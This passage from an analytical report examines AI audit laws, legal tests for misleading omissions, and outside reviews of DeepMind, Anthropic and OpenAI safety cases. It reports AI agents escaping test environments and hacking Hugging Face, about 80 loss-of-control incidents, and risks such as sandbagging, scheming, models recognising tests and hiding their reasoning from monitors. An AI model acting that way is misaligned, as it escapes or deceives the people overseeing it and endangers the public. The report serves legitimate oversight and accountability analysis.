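SB 813 creates a scheme alongside the registry in which the state's Government Operations Agency will designate some auditors as "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to the scheme's standards will be relevant but not conclusive evidence.

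The agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an organisation manages its conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. The organisation can charge the developer market rates, but not a fee that depends on the result. It must report every year to the agency and the legislature on any change in its funding that affects its independence. The agency can suspend or remove organisations under procedures that it has yet to write.

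The table applies the three laws to some common ties. Where a law is unclear, the entry follows the most natural reading of its text.

| Tie | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The auditing firm owns shares in the developer | Forbids it | Almost certainly forbids it | Agency must consider it |
| One auditor on the team owns shares | Requires disclosure | Probably forbids it | Agency must consider it |
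| The firm sells the developer's products | Unclear | Forbids it if likely to impair independence | Agency must consider it |
| The firm built the safeguard it is checking | No specific rule | Forbids it | No specific rule |
| An auditor did the same work for the developer last year | Requires disclosure if it is a conflict | Forbids it | No specific rule |
| An auditor joins the developer after the audit | No specific rule | Allows it | No specific rule |
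| The fee depends on the result | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Forbids it |

AB 1405 has much stricter rules on auditors' ties than on disclosing those ties to the public. The registry will show each auditor's name, certifications, methods and a description of up to 500 words. It won't have to show who owns the auditor, who funds it or which developers are its clients. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, but people can't report ties they don't know about. The agency can investigate, remove an auditor from the registry or refer the case to the attorney general.

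The audit report must describe "any material gaps" in the evidence or access available to the auditor, and anything within the scope that the auditor didn't assess. This is almost exactly what a reader needs. The law requires the auditor to give the report to the client, but doesn't require either of them to publish it.

### AEF-1 and other voluntary standards

Most outside evaluations of AI models are not legally required audits, so voluntary standards matter more to them than these laws do. One such standard, AEF-1, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that evaluate AI. It covers an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and the disclosure of its financial dependence on the developer.

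Transluce will use the standard for its pilot with OpenAI. It has already disclosed what OpenAI provides instead of a fee and how much control OpenAI has over Transluce's staff, access and report.

A reader who knows all this can judge how much to discount the report, even though OpenAI kept a good deal of control. But the standard is voluntary for evaluators. Those with the most embarrassing ties have the least reason to adopt it, and readers may not know that a report should have included a disclosure statement.

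Governments have also published guidance. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) sets out voluntary practices for outside evaluators. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to state what a test is for and what kind of user it represents. A model that seems safe with ordinary users may not be safe with a skilled attacker, so readers can easily misread a result without that context.

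Company promises are even weaker. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House on 29 September 2026. They promised to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. A company could keep its promise to hire an auditor without publishing anything about the audit.

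### Stricter safeguards and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose rules closer to those for financial auditors. Lead auditors would hold no equity in the developer. They would face a cooling-off period before moving between auditor and developer, and the rules would limit the other services an auditor could sell to a company it audits. Public registers would show who does the audits.

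These proposals would fill several gaps in the new laws. A ban on equity would apply to individual shareholders, who may only have to disclose their shares under Illinois's law. A cooling-off period would restore something like the 12-month rule that California's legislators dropped. Limits on other services would address Accenture's position more directly than a ban on financial interests, because they cover the business relationship.

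In such a small field, a strict limit, such as a two-year ban on auditing a former employer, would exclude the people who best understand the company's systems while their knowledge is fresh. AB 1405 offers a reasonable compromise for newly hired auditors. It bars a former employee from auditing her old subject for a year but lets her audit other things.

The paper's AI Assurance Levels address a different problem: readers can't tell a deep audit from a shallow one. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, a newsletter article about the paper, points out that outside auditors usually work through the same public interface as customers and rarely examine training data or code. Developers also measure risk in different ways, so audit results are hard to compare.

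Level 1 is a time-limited check that relies heavily on what the company provides, and auditors take less on trust at each higher level. Level 4 is continuous and should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Since the paper puts current practice at level 1 and considers the top two levels not yet achievable, level 2 is the only improvement available for now.

A yearly audit like the one in Illinois, based largely on material the developer supplies, would probably be near the bottom of this scale. The act doesn't require auditors to state a level. If they did, even a reader who skipped the methods section would see that a clean result at level 1 can't rule out deception.

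### Objections to requiring more

The first objection is cost. Koivula and Tlaie argue that demand for independent assessments is growing without a suitable way to pay for them, and that donations are too unpredictable to cover the shortfall. They want AI companies to pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would set up with money from its founding members. That would spread the cost, but the Forum represents the companies being assessed, so those companies would need to give up control over which evaluators got the money.

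The laws limit the burden on developers in some ways. Illinois's audit rule covers only large developers, and the state can let them comply by following an equivalent federal law, if one exists. New York copied California's requirement for transparency reports. Even so, Levi and colleagues describe the result as an emerging patchwork of state laws, and a national standard would be cheaper to follow.

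AB 1405 may burden small evaluators more than large ones. It requires auditors to pay an annual fee, keep their records for ten years and manage conflicts formally. A big accounting firm already does most of this, but a nonprofit with 40 staff might decide that compliance audits aren't worth the effort. The work would then go to consultancies, which tend to have the most other business with developers. This is a good argument for keeping the paperwork light, but hardly one against disclosure, since stating who paid for a report takes only a sentence.

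Security is a better reason for withholding information. The UK AI Security Institute summarises the Canadian institute's position as maximum transparency combined with "selective disclosure". Evaluators would explain their aims and methods but withhold datasets on dangerous weapons or cyberattacks, and techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards.

Security doesn't require secrecy about the fee, the refused requests or the developer's right to approve the text, but it does make it harder to give auditors the evidence they need. Illinois addresses this by letting auditors read sensitive files on site while limiting what they can copy. An auditor who can't keep notes may struggle to defend an unfavourable finding months later, especially if the developer disputes it. A sealed copy kept on the developer's premises would protect both sides.

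Another objection is that the industry will write the standards. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, and AB 1405 refers to widely recognised industry standards where they exist. Few such standards exist for AI safety, so whoever writes them first will largely decide what the laws mean. One candidate is the Frontier Model Forum (2025), whose report on third-party assessments describes its member companies' practices and recommends such assessments "where appropriate". If a developer decides when an assessment is appropriate, it can avoid the ones it fears most.

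Industry groups have also tried to influence the laws. A California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version of AB 1405 lists industry associations among the bill's opponents. Under SB 813, working groups on standards must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as AI safety experts. The engineers should be included because they know how the systems work and where tests go wrong, and competition might make them willing to expose each other's weak practices. But they share an interest in cheap audits, so the agency should publish who proposed each standard and who objected.

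### What no rule requires

The table shows which of the five facts each main instrument requires someone to disclose. A law that bans a tie without requiring anyone to disclose it gets no credit for the ban.

| Fact | SB 53 and RAISE | Illinois SB 315 | AB 1405 and SB 813 | EU Code | AEF-1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who paid the evaluator | No | Not directly, though the developer must hire the auditor | Changes in funding, reported to the state (SB 813) | No | Yes |
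| Its other business with the developer | No | Conflicts of the people on the audit, in the published report | No | No | Where it creates financial dependence |
| Access the developer refused | No | Nature of the information reviewed, but not refusals | Material gaps, reported to the client only (AB 1405) | No | Yes |
| Who could change the text | No | Explains the developer's redactions, but not changes to drafts | No | No | Yes |
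| Tests left out of the report | Summaries of risk assessment results only | Summaries of risk assessment results only | Parts of the scope not assessed, reported to the client only (AB 1405) | Fuller results for the regulator, a summary at most for the public | Doesn't cover the developer's own tests |

None of the binding rules discussed here requires anyone to tell the public what access a developer refused or whether the developer could veto an evaluator's text. AEF-1 covers both, but only for evaluators that choose to use it. Legislators could fix much of this by requiring developers to publish the report on gaps that AB 1405 already requires auditors to write.

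Unreported tests are harder to address because no instrument requires developers to publish a list of every safety test they planned or ran. Developers must summarise the results of assessments made under their own frameworks, but they have some freedom to decide which tests fall under those frameworks. An outside evaluator that discloses everything about its own work may still not know that the developer ran a test and withheld an unfavourable result.

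## When an omission counts as misleading in law and accounting

A developer can break the law by leaving out a fact that no rule requires it to disclose, if the omission makes the rest of a report misleading. American securities law, consumer law and the new state AI laws each have a test for this, and so do accountants. Only the AI laws deal specifically with AI models, and they are very new, so applying any of these tests to a safety report takes some guesswork.

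In an invented example, a developer writes in its system card, "Outside experts tested the model and found no critical capability." This is literally true, but the developer has left out that the experts had only three days, that they couldn't switch off the model's safeguards, and that it approved the text of their findings.

### Facts that would matter to an investor

The standard American test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). TSC's shareholders had to vote on a sale of the company to National Industries, which already owned 34% of the voting shares. The document they received reported an investment bank's favourable opinion of the deal. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the document left out unfavourable information from a later letter by the same bank.

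A lower court had counted as material any fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court worried that companies would respond by burying shareholders in trivial detail, so it required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. Under that standard, none of the omitted facts was so clearly material that Northway could win without a trial.

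In other words, the missing fact must be likely to have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information. The law firm Proskauer notes that the Court repeated this wording in 2011, in a case about Matrixx, whose cold remedy had allegedly caused some users to lose their sense of smell. The Court rejected Matrixx's argument that reports of this side effect couldn't be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant. By the same reasoning, an AI developer couldn't dismiss two escapes from a test environment solely because there were only two.

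In the invented case, information about the safeguards would probably be material to investors. If the developer expects $3 billion of revenue from the model next year, investors would want to know that someone might yet find a critical capability and force the model off the market. But investors care mostly about money, so a capability that would harm strangers without costing the company anything might not be material to them.

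### Silence and half-truths

A material omission isn't always illegal. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024) concerned a company whose subsidiary stored a fuel oil with a sulphur content of about 3%. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped the sulphur content of shipping fuel at 0.5%, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that storage contracts had dropped, partly because the market for the oil had declined, and its share price fell 41%.

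Moab, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5(b), which bans untrue statements about material facts when people buy or sell securities. The rule also bans leaving out a material fact if the "statements made" are misleading without it. Moab pointed out that another regulation required Macquarie to report known trends that could affect its business, so investors would take silence to mean that there were none.

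The Court unanimously rejected this argument. Saying nothing is a "pure omission", which Rule 10b-5(b) doesn't cover even if another regulation required the company to speak. The rule does cover half-truths, statements that leave out "critical qualifying information". The Court likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to him telling them he had dessert.

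The invented sentence is of the second kind. Once the developer reports that experts found nothing, it must also disclose whatever investors need to understand that result. Saying nothing about the experts would not have broken this rule, even if they had found a critical capability, unless the silence made another of the developer's statements misleading. California could still penalise the developer for that silence, because SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators.

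Kramer Levin's *Supreme Court Resolves Circuit Split* notes that the Court gave no guidance on when a half-truth is misleading, so lower courts would have to decide whether the three days alone are enough.

### What an opinion implies about its basis

Whether a capability is "critical" partly depends on judgment, so the developer might argue that it only reported an opinion. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that argument in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, told buyers of its shares that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it for allegedly taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. Pension funds that had bought the shares complained that one of Omnicare's own lawyers had warned of a heightened risk in a particular contract.

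The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But an opinion can imply facts about what the company looked into or knew, and it can mislead if the real facts are different and the company leaves them out. The Venture Alley, a law blog, explains that investors would expect an opinion about legality to rest on a "meaningful legal inquiry" and to "fairly align" with what the company knew.

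A company doesn't have to disclose every fact that counts against an opinion it states. In the Omnicare case, the US Supreme Court thought a company could leave out a single junior lawyer's doubts about a practice if six senior colleagues had approved it. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone.

"We believe the model has no critical capability, based on outside testing" would likewise imply that the testing could have found one. Three days of testing with the safeguards on would hardly qualify. But an AI developer could probably legally omit one researcher's objections if colleagues had considered and rejected them. Readers of a safety case may well want to know about those objections, so the law requires less disclosure than they need.

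Whether an omission is misleading also depends on industry custom, which the law firm Goodwin (2015) lists among the things a court must consider, along with any hedges and the surrounding text. If evaluators usually get only a few days, an investor who knows that won't assume they had longer. Poor practice across the industry could therefore make it easier to defend leaving out that the evaluators had only three days.

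The developer could avoid most of this trouble by stating the basis of its opinion, which the Court suggested as a protection. It could write, "Outside experts tested the model for three days with its safeguards on and found no critical capability. We approved their text." Without such a statement, an investor would struggle to sue because, as Goodwin notes, the investor has to identify particular facts about the company's inquiry or knowledge, and outsiders seldom have them.

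### Who can use the securities rules

Each of the three cases involved a different rule. The rule in TSC covers documents that ask shareholders for their votes. The rule in Omnicare, section 11 of the Securities Act, covers the registration statement a company files before selling securities to the public. Buyers can sue under section 11 without proving that the company meant to deceive, and omitting a fact can be enough for liability if the law required the statement to include it.

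Rule 10b-5 covers shares in private companies too, but investors have to prove that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly. The rule could apply to a system card if the developer should have expected investors to rely on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, can also enforce these rules. A hospital that bought access to the developer's model couldn't sue under any of them, and neither could the victim of a cyberattack that used the model.

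### The Federal Trade Commission's test

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a broader ban on deceiving consumers. Its 1983 policy statement sets out a test with three parts:

1. A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
2. It would mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. If the company is addressing a particular group, such as security professionals, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
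3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that anyone actually fell for it.

The FTC also treats half-truths differently from silence, but it can find silence unfair even when it isn't deceptive. International Harvester sold tractors that could spray hot fuel when a driver opened the filler cap. In 1984 the FTC decided that the company's failure to give an adequate warning was not deceptive, but was unfair, because it caused serious injuries that farmers couldn't reasonably have avoided. An AI developer that kept quiet about a known danger in its product might face a similar charge.

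The FTC's endorsement guides are directly relevant to the invented sentence. Under these guides, an expert who endorses a product should have tested it as thoroughly as someone with that expertise would normally need to. Three days would rarely be enough to rule out a critical capability, and the safeguards would have undermined even a longer test. The guides also call for disclosure of any connection between endorser and seller that readers wouldn't expect and that could affect how much they trust the endorsement, which probably includes the developer's approval of the text.

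Consumers can't sue under this law. The FTC has to bring the case, and it usually seeks an order to stop the practice, with penalties if the company breaks the order.

### Misleading statements under SB 53 and the RAISE Act

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also must not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The wording isn't limited to documents the law requires, so it should also apply to blog posts and interviews.

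The law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Only the attorney general can sue, and only large developers face penalties.

If "critical" means able to cause a catastrophe, the invented sentence falls under SB 53. The developer knew all three facts, so it would have to argue that it was reasonable to leave them out. That argument might work for the three days, if its rivals describe their tests the same way. Leaving out the safeguards would be much harder to defend, because they change what the result means. The case for leaving out the approval of the text is less clear, because the approval concerns the experts' independence more than the risk. The experts could publish the same sentence on their own website without breaking this rule, since they aren't developers.

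The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 forbade large developers to "knowingly" make false or materially misleading statements or omissions in or about the documents the act required. An honest but careless developer would not have broken this rule. The amended act appears to adopt California's wording and its good-faith exception instead. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

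Nobody yet knows how strictly courts will read these clauses. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it believed it had complied, and the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and other incidents. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements when it repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure, isolated environments. The state argues that OpenAI in fact ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told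 it days later.

The introduction to California's complaint against OpenAI presents the company's omissions mainly as obstruction of the state's investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the complaint's allegation that OpenAI withheld details of "the full universe of incidents". OpenAI had told the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says the company has publicly disclosed fewer incidents, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

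Withholding facts from an investigator is different from misleading the public, but the 80 incidents could matter to both complaints. If OpenAI publicly described a handful of incidents in a way that implied there were no others, it told a half-truth. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta calling the attack "only one of 80 known incidents", which could give the impression of 80 attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that the 80 are losses of control that the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

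The suit rests on two general California laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisances. The first bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The complaint's title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the state could bring it in indirectly, since a practice that breaks another law can count as unlawful. California wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so it would need to prove 400 violations to get $1 million from any one defendant. It has also asked the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, which could be worth far more.

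OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told NPR that California's suit seemed to pick on one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers have found. He also said the company had worked extensively and transparently to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions.

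The first part of OpenAI's answer may help it rebut the charge of carelessness, but other companies' failures don't make its own assurances accurate. Its later reports also don't settle whether those assurances were accurate. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

Florida had already sued OpenAI over ChatGPT in June. Its case is closer to a claim of omission, because the state Attorney General's Office accuses the company of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

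### How accountants treat an omission

Accountants use ISAE 3000 when they check something other than past financial accounts, such as a company's report on its carbon emissions. It is a professional standard rather than a law, and binds only those who claim to follow it. The accountants compare the company's report with criteria for what it should contain. Any difference is a misstatement, and the definition explicitly includes omissions.

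If the criteria call for the length of a test, a report that omits it is misstated, so an accountant doesn't need to distinguish a half-truth from silence. The misstatement is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence readers' decisions. The word "could" makes this standard somewhat broader than the Supreme Court's, which depends on what a reasonable shareholder would consider important.

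If the accountant finds no material problem and has enough evidence, she gives a clean conclusion. Otherwise, her choice depends on what went wrong and how much of the report it affects:

| | The problem is confined to one part | The problem undermines the whole report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The report contains a material misstatement | Qualified: acceptable "except for" that part | Adverse: the report is wrong |
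| Evidence is missing, and the gap could be material | Qualified | Disclaimer: the accountant reaches no conclusion |

An accountant checking the system card against criteria that require disclosure of test conditions would ask the developer to add the missing facts. If the developer refused, she would give a qualified conclusion for a sentence that was a minor part of the card, or an adverse one if the card's whole case for safety depended on that sentence.

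The auditor's answer would be different if she were checking whether the model really had no critical capability. She would need results from the model without its safeguards, and there aren't any. She would therefore have to disclaim an opinion, which doesn't mean she thinks the model is dangerous. If she could see this coming when the developer first proposed the terms, the standard would normally require her to turn down the job.

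"Found no critical capability" resembles what accountants call limited assurance, in which they report only that "nothing has come to our attention". The standard ISAE 3000 requires them to summarise the work they did and to warn readers that it was less than they would do for a full opinion. If the outside experts had followed this standard, readers would probably have learned about the three days and the safeguards.

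Disclosure alone wouldn't solve the problem of the developer approving the text. Accountants can let a client correct factual errors in a draft, but they lose the independence the standard requires if the client can veto their conclusion.

### Where the tests disagree

The invented sentence as it stands would probably fail all four tests, mainly because of the safeguards. The tests give different results when the circumstances change. The table assumes that the missing facts are material and that the securities rules apply.

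| What the developer did | Securities law | FTC | SB 53 | ISAE 3000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published the sentence and knew the missing facts | Misleading | Deceptive | Misleading, unless leaving them out was reasonable | Misstated |
| Gave the facts in an appendix 150 pages later | Probably not misleading | Possibly still deceptive | Unclear | Depends on the criteria |
| Left the safeguards on by mistake, honestly believing they were off | Liable under section 11, but not Rule 10b-5 unless reckless | Deceptive | Exempt if the belief was reasonable | Misstated |
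| Published nothing about the test | Section 11 only, if the law required the fact | Not usually deceptive, but possibly unfair | Not a misleading statement, but may break the duty to publish | Misstated if the criteria require it |

Under securities law, investors are expected to read a document as a whole, so an appendix can correct a misleading summary. The FTC considers the overall impression ordinary people get, which fine print often doesn't change. The FTC's approach suits system cards better, because few customers will read a 150-page card to find out what "tested" means.

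A reader deciding whether to trust the model needs to know whether the report misleads, even if the developer made an honest mistake. Section 11, the FTC's test and ISAE 3000 address that question, so they are more useful to the reader than a test of intent, which helps a court decide whether to punish the developer.

Several of these rules are more lenient on silence than on half-truths, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer to delete the sentence rather than complete it. California's suit could give lawyers more reason to advise this, since it uses OpenAI's own reports of its agents' misbehaviour as evidence against the company. A duty to publish the conditions of every outside test would make deleting the sentence as risky as leaving it incomplete.

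## How reviewers find what a safety case leaves out

The legal tests for misleading omissions help only once somebody has noticed that a fact is missing. A reviewer can find omissions by breaking the argument into steps and checking whether each one is supported. She can also compare the report with other documents, such as a checklist, a plan the developer wrote before testing, or another report on the same model. Both approaches work much better if the developer answers her questions.

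### Taking the argument apart

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced a method for this in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). It applies to engineered systems in general, and a reviewer can use it in four steps:

1. Restate each claim precisely enough that it could turn out to be false. "The model is safe" might become "The model cannot take over a company server without staff noticing within a day."
2. Write out each inference from evidence to claim, including assumptions the author left unstated.
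3. Search for defeaters, the specific reasons to doubt a claim or an inference.
4. Record whether the author has answered each defeater, accepted it as a remaining risk or left it open.

A defeater can challenge a claim itself or only the support for it. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls the first kind rebutting and the second undercutting. Suppose a developer claims, based on tests, that its model can't break into a bank's network. A transcript of the model breaking in would rebut the claim. Learning that the testers' software crashed halfway through would only undercut it, since the model might still be unable to break in.

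Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend counter-cases, in which someone argues for the opposite conclusion as well as they can. People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour, so it helps to assign someone to look for evidence against it.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies the method to a claim that monitoring detects every new kind of cyberattack within a day. A reviewer might object that the monitor recognises only attacks that resemble past ones. The developer could answer by showing that the monitor caught unfamiliar attacks in a drill, or could add a second monitor. Otherwise the developer has to accept the doubt as a risk of going ahead. The method sets no limit on how much doubt is acceptable, so its users have to choose one.

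A reviewer can do all this with only a written argument and plenty of time. She can identify steps that nothing in the document supports, but she can't tell whether the developer has the evidence and left it out.

### An outside review of DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) tried the method on a safety case that Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025. The DeepMind researchers argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. They said a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, roughly an understanding of what it is and what setting it is in, to do so. They tested Gemini on stand-in tasks and concluded that it lacked at least one of these abilities.

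Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. Phuong clarified the main claim before they started, and DeepMind could comment on a draft near the end. The main text of the review doesn't report any reply. With so little contact, the reviewers had to reconstruct missing material themselves, when they might otherwise have sent the case back and asked for it.

Bloomfield, one of the reviewers, helped invent the method, so the review was partly a demonstration of it. But DeepMind's paper is public, and readers can check the criticisms against it.

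Several of the criticisms concern what the case covers. DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties in a single incident. They couldn't tell whether the claim was about the bare model or the model with tools and long-term memory. The claim applied to "internal deployment", which could mean one research group or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees. DeepMind also didn't describe what behaviour would make the case invalid. That omission matters because the case relies on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are working to improve because they also make products more useful.

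The reviewers thought the test results gave moderate support to the claim that Gemini did poorly on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support to the claim that matters, that Gemini lacks the tested abilities in real use. DeepMind also hadn't ruled out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

### From a claim about oversight to the missing evidence

DeepMind's claim that a scheming model needs exceptional stealth depends on the premise that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". If ordinary supervision stops nearly all human saboteurs, an AI model under similar supervision would have to be stealthier than nearly all humans.

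DeepMind described its evidence for the claim about people as "threat modelling and examples". Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph asserting that supervision had historically stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over the company, with no worked examples, case studies or data.

The reviewers then looked for counterexamples in which serious harm occurred without stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million.

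The Knight Capital loss is below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike is a clear counterexample. Both incidents were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that its claim concerns deliberate sabotage, which colleagues might notice in other ways. But a saboteur could make the same change and call it a mistake. To answer the objection, DeepMind would have to list the changes that one employee or one model can make to important systems, say who checks each change, and show how often the checks catch a harmful one. It may well have some of this information, but the reviewers didn't find it in the paper.

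If a model can do severe harm without exceptional stealth, Gemini's low stealth scores are no longer evidence of safety, and the safety case depends on situational awareness alone.

Some of the other criticisms seem harsh. The reviewers couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. They also praised the case as unusually explicit. This let them trace the claim about oversight to a single paragraph, so a long list of defeaters may just mean that the author wrote clearly.

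### What METR learned by asking Anthropic

Unlike Barrett and colleagues, METR had contact with the developer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared an unredacted draft of the risk report and an internal team's review of it. The report covered the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. METR also sent Anthropic a list of assumptions to confirm or deny.

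Some of the assumptions were about whether Anthropic's training had put pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it answers. Staff read this reasoning to catch bad intentions, and a model that is penalized for voicing them may learn to hide them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic may not have known this before METR asked, in which case it couldn't have disclosed the omission itself.

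METR planned to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but completed only one interview before publishing. METR's list of issues shrank from 23 to 12 as Anthropic revised the report, although some of the 12 were new.

Anthropic also asked METR to judge the redactions. METR considered how much Anthropic had cut, whether the stated reasons were true, whether the benefits of secrecy outweighed the harm to the public, and whether the cuts were material to any of METR's disagreements. Two cuts were material to its assessment: an estimate of how far Anthropic had scaled up the computing behind Opus 4, and details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR agreed that both should stay secret. Anthropic told readers, at METR's suggestion, that METR had seen them.

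METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) applied the same test to a report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had removed five passages, and METR found that they had little influence on its conclusions. It thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

This test covers only text that an author wrote and then cut. Anthropic gave METR some important facts only in correspondence, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic should have published them. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward power-seeking, but told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. A basic human check of the unscanned tasks removed much of METR's worry. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on secretly completing suspicious side tasks, and said that the model was probably worse at this than reported. This disclosure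 made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried about Anthropic's other experiments.

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was "very low but not negligible". Its main disagreement was over whether Anthropic's tests of the model's intentions would have caught a problem. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which was evidence nobody had on the day of release.

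Anthropic revised its draft after seeing METR's comments, and METR then dropped eight issues, two of them significant. One was that Anthropic's argument focused on bad goals arising from reinforcement learning, when they could also come from other stages of training. METR (2026) expected the public version to change in the same way.

### Sixteen employees and one missing answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, also claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating scientific research. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy for the model, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The company asked them whether modest improvements to the model's tools could let it replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Anthropic reported, "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold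 as defined."

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic's account of people's answers wasn't accurate. Five people first gave answers that implied more risk, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. Four then gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and Anthropic counted that as a no.

The most reassuring answer the survey offered was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody believed the model met the threshold. The survey's introduction also told employees that Anthropic would use the results to rule the threshold in or out, and Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations,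 but it had only summaries of them.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating a dangerous field of research. It said it would likely have disagreed if it had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. If the review had given only METR's verdict, readers would not have known how weak Anthropic's evidence was.

Part of the problem was visible in public documents. The system card for Opus 4.6 mentioned the five original answers, but the model's sabotage report stated that 0 of 16 participants thought it could replace an entry-level researcher. METR noticed the difference in March but wrote that all five had changed their answers. It learned about the missing one only during the later review, when Anthropic described the follow-up in more detail.

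METR published one review of the original text and another that allowed for the corrections it expected. The summary of the second therefore reports no problems with how Anthropic presented its evidence. METR explains the miscount in an appendix, so someone who read only that summary could miss it. METR disclosed that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of either 2026 report. The research review took about two months, and it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a later and more capable model.

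### The thresholds OpenAI kept to itself

In October 2025 METR published a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and retrain. Before releasing it, OpenAI had retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker could achieve. METR reviewed only the method. It made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, and OpenAI required that each be possible in 14 business days.

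OpenAI counted nine recommendations as adopted. METR counted eight as adopted and an urgent one as only partly addressed, which may explain the difference. That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for when a model has "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI considers it dangerous.

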